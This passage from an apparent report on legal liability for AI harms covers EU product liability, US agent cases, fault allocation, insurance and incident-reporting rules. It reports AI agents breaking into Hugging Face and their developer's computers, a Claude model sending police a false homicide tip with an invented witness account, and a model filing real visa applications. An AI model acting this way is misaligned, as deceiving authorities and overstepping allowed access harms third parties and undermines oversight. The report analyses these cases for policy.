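A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge anyone could access, so a developer can't use its own ignorance as a defence. If the developer still controls the product, for example because it can send out updates, the court can also consider knowledge that became available after the sale. Countries can remove this defence for certain types of product.

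The philosophers' disagreement about how specific foresight has to be could matter again under this defence. Perhaps nobody could have discovered before the sale that the robot dog would learn to gallop, but any engineer could have discovered that a machine able to learn new movements was heavy and fast enough to hurt a child. The courts will have to decide which of these was the defect, though the preamble's sentence about unexpected behaviour favours the second.

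#### Why the refused loan applicants could not use it

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data the owner does not use professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. The immigrants the bank refused would therefore have no claim under it unless one could show, for instance, that a defect in the model had caused a psychiatric illness.

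The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped the applicants. It covered claims based on fault, including claims about discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The Product Liability Directive will therefore remain the main EU standard for AI product liability for the foreseeable future, according to Lexis+, a legal information service. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, data-protection law and each country's ordinary rules on fault.

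### Who answers for an AI agent in the United States

The United States has no equivalent federal law, and courts are applying older rules to AI agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed an agent had authorised what it did. Victims could also claim that the developer designed the agent badly, left out safeguards or failed to warn users. Developers and their business customers can agree by contract who will pay, but the contract does not bind a consumer who never signed it.

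Developers' position is the least certain. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. Two early cases suggest that a company cannot always pass responsibility to its customers:

- A court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its tool had acted as an agent of the employers. If courts accepted the same theory for lending, the vendor of the bank's loan model could have to answer to the applicants directly.
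- In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. Perplexity's appeal is pending.

According to PYMNTS, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who built, changed or used an AI system from blaming the harm on the system since January 2026. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so the law does not settle which of them should pay.

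#### Classifying agents like animals

Animal law can make owners pay for harm they did not choose. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose something similar for AI. They classify systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

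| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives business advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Responsibility for harm caused by AI systems can be compared to responsibility for harm caused by animals. The owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation. Society mostly tolerates foxes, but someone who deliberately releases a malicious model of this kind, or is extremely careless, could still be liable. Medieval communities killed wolves because they were dangerous and no owner controlled them.

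The scheme works well for a system with one obvious owner, such as New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told business owners that they could take a share of workers' tips. The bank's loan model is harder to classify because the vendor built it and the bank used it, and the scheme does not by itself settle which of them is the owner. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seem more like pit bulls that got through the fence than like the wolves Farrar compares them to, because they had an owner, which California has since sued.

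Under traditional common law, the owner of a domestic animal is liable without fault only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous. An owner can learn this from a dog's first bite. A similar rule for AI agents would make developers liable for repeated misbehaviour they already knew about, but the first victim would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

#### The suits over chatbots

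Several states are now testing in court how much harm a chatbot's developer should have expected. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

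OpenAI could not have known what its chatbot would write to a particular teenager, but a developer with millions of users can expect rare situations to occur regularly. If 100 million people use a chatbot each week and one in 10,000 of them is considering suicide, it will talk to 10,000 such people that week. It is probably harder to determine whether better safeguards were available and whether the chatbot's answers made a difference to someone who was already in danger.

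Courts may not decide what was foreseeable in these suits, because a state can sometimes win a case about misleading safety claims without proving that the company expected any particular injury, and the parties may settle first.

### When the party most at fault cannot pay

Proving that someone is liable does not guarantee that they can pay. Suppose a developer expects its system to cause one accident, with losses of $10 million. A court would assign 67% of the fault to the operator, who has only $0.3 million, and 33% to the developer, which can pay any amount. (The jury in Benavides v. Tesla divided the fault in the same proportions.)

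Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The operator owes $6.7 million but can pay only $0.3 million, and the developer pays $3.3 million. Under joint liability, the victims can collect the whole amount from either party, so the developer has to cover what the operator cannot pay.

| | Several liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Operator pays | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
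| Developer pays | $3.3 million | $9.7 million |
| Victims recover | $3.6 million | $10 million |
| Victims lose | $6.4 million | Nothing |

Someone has to bear the missing $6.4 million, and under several liability it is the victims, who did nothing wrong. Joint liability spares them by making a developer with a third of the fault pay nearly all the damages, which can seem unfair.

Similarly, under the EU's directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim the full amount even if a third party's carelessness helped cause the damage. The manufacturer may be able to recover some of that amount from the third party.

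#### The precaution that nobody buys

Suppose the developer could prevent the accident by spending $4 million. Society would gain $6 million, but under several liability the developer would save only $3.3 million, so it would decline. Under joint liability it would save $9.7 million, so it would take the precaution.

A well-set negligence standard can also solve the problem. Suppose courts expect a reasonable developer to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, an idea that the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. A developer that spends the $4 million meets the standard and owes nothing if an accident happens. If it doesn't spend the money, it is negligent, and it owes all $10 million when the operator took proper care, because negligence law divides a loss only among careless parties. The developer therefore has good reason to spend the $4 million.

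This solution depends on what the developer expects of the operator. If the developer expects carelessness, it can count on paying only 33%, and the precaution again costs it more than it saves. That expectation would often be realistic, since people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, and an operator with $0.3 million has no financial reason to spend more than that on care. The negligence standard then has to be combined with joint liability, so that a negligent developer risks paying nearly the whole loss.

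The court also needs to know that the precaution existed, what it cost and how much harm it would have prevented. The developer usually has this information and may not want to share it. If the court instead judges the developer by what its competitors do, and none of them takes the precaution, the developer may escape liability.

### Insurance and its limits

A law could require the operator to carry $7 million of liability insurance. The insurer would then pay the operator's $6.7 million share, and the victims would recover their full damages even under several liability.

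The developer would still owe only $3.3 million, so it would still decline the precaution unless insurers charged operators less for using a safer system. An operator could then pay the developer an extra $1 million for the safer version and save more than that on premiums, which would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer too. But insurers would have to tell safe systems from unsafe ones, and they have few past claims to learn from, especially when developers replace their models every few months.

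Insurers also rely on accidents happening independently. One driver's crash doesn't make another driver crash, but if a vendor sells the same faulty model to five banks, all five may file claims at once. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, and many US states do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages. A very large disaster could cost more than any insurer can pay.

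The EU directive does not require companies to buy insurance, but the Commission must report by December 2030 on whether product liability insurance is available. When a liable company is insolvent, countries can pay victims from a compensation fund. Under the directive, this money should preferably not come from taxpayers.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Victims can sue only if they know that an AI system harmed them. Developers often have the best evidence, and a duty to report can require them to disclose it before anyone files a claim.

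From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. California's SB 53 already requires reports within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

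A short reporting deadline matters most when another incident could soon follow. If OpenAI had recognised the attack on Hugging Face by 13 July 2026, a 72-hour deadline would have passed before its agents broke into its own research computers on 19 July. A 15-day deadline would have passed on 28 July. But a company that reports after three days may not understand what happened, so a regulator would need to accept a brief first report and ask for details later.

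Voluntary databases cover more kinds of harm, including small ones. But the AI Incident Database, for example, relies mainly on the news, and journalists cannot report incidents that only the developer could detect. Developers have little reason to volunteer incidents that might lead to a lawsuit. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A database with large gaps cannot provide that record, and it cannot show whether incidents are increasing or companies are only reporting more of them.

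### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

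Anthropic had foreseen some of the danger and told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden submitting forms. Like the bans in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, the instructions covered only the problems their writers had thought of.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

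Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the company discovered them in late September. It then took more than 72 hours, but probably less than 15 days, to tell the police. Neither state law would likely have required a report, because both cover critical safety incidents and this tip apparently hurt nobody. Even for a serious incident, the deadline starts when the developer learns of it, so a company that monitors its models poorly has longer to report.

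One remedy would be to count the reporting deadline from when the developer should have noticed the harm. The EU's directive uses a similar test for victims, who have three years to sue from the day they knew, or reasonably should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Lawmakers could also require developers to log what their agents do on outside websites and check the logs within a set time.

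The same disclosure included 20 visa applications that a Claude model submitted to the State Department in May and August. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to use a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

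The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and repair the harm. The task force called the process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it named no penalties. A Pentagon official is now designing the process for reporting incidents to the federal government.

Companies may report more incidents if doing so exposes them to less liability. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report incidents. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators could similarly reduce fines for AI companies that report incidents, without reducing what those companies owe victims. But a company that expects victims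 to use its report against it in court will still have a reason not to report, so a penalty for concealment would probably be needed too.

### Whether liability deters useful products

A company may have to pay for all the harm its product causes but cannot charge for all the good it does. If a diagnostic system saves ten patients for each one it harms, the developer might still withdraw it because of the lawsuits, and more patients would then die. American vaccine makers left the market in the 1980s after many lawsuits. Congress responded by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault.

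Evidence suggests that this effect reaches suppliers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when lawsuits over implants made it riskier to supply the materials for them. AI developers also supply many other companies, so a rule that makes them pay for every customer's mistakes could lead them to stop selling to hospitals. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation and only very high costs with less. Both studies concern physical products, so they are only a rough guide to software.

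A negligence rule deters less than strict liability because a careful company does not have to pay. If the precaution in the $10 million example had cost $12 million, the developer could have sold the system without it and owed nothing under Hand's test, but the victims would have borne the loss. A compensation fund could pay them without driving the developer out of the market. If a product does more harm than good even with sensible precautions, discouraging it is the right result.

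### Whether liability comes too late

The jury in Benavides v. Tesla reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. Damages cannot bring back someone who was killed, and a court cannot help a loan applicant who never learns why the bank refused.

However, liability is supposed to work mainly by preventing accidents. The developer in the example spends $4 million because it expects to lose more if it doesn't, and nobody has to sue. This works only if the developer foresees the harm and believes that victims would discover it, sue and win.

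It also requires the developer to have enough assets to pay for the harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion builds a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company, like the operator with $0.3 million, cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. It would therefore decline a $1 billion precaution that removed the danger.

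In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay before any catastrophe, while it still had money and could change its system. But a jury would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that never happened, and two juries could easily reach very different figures. Audits and safety frameworks do not depend on such an estimate in court, which is a reason to use them alongside liability for the largest risks.
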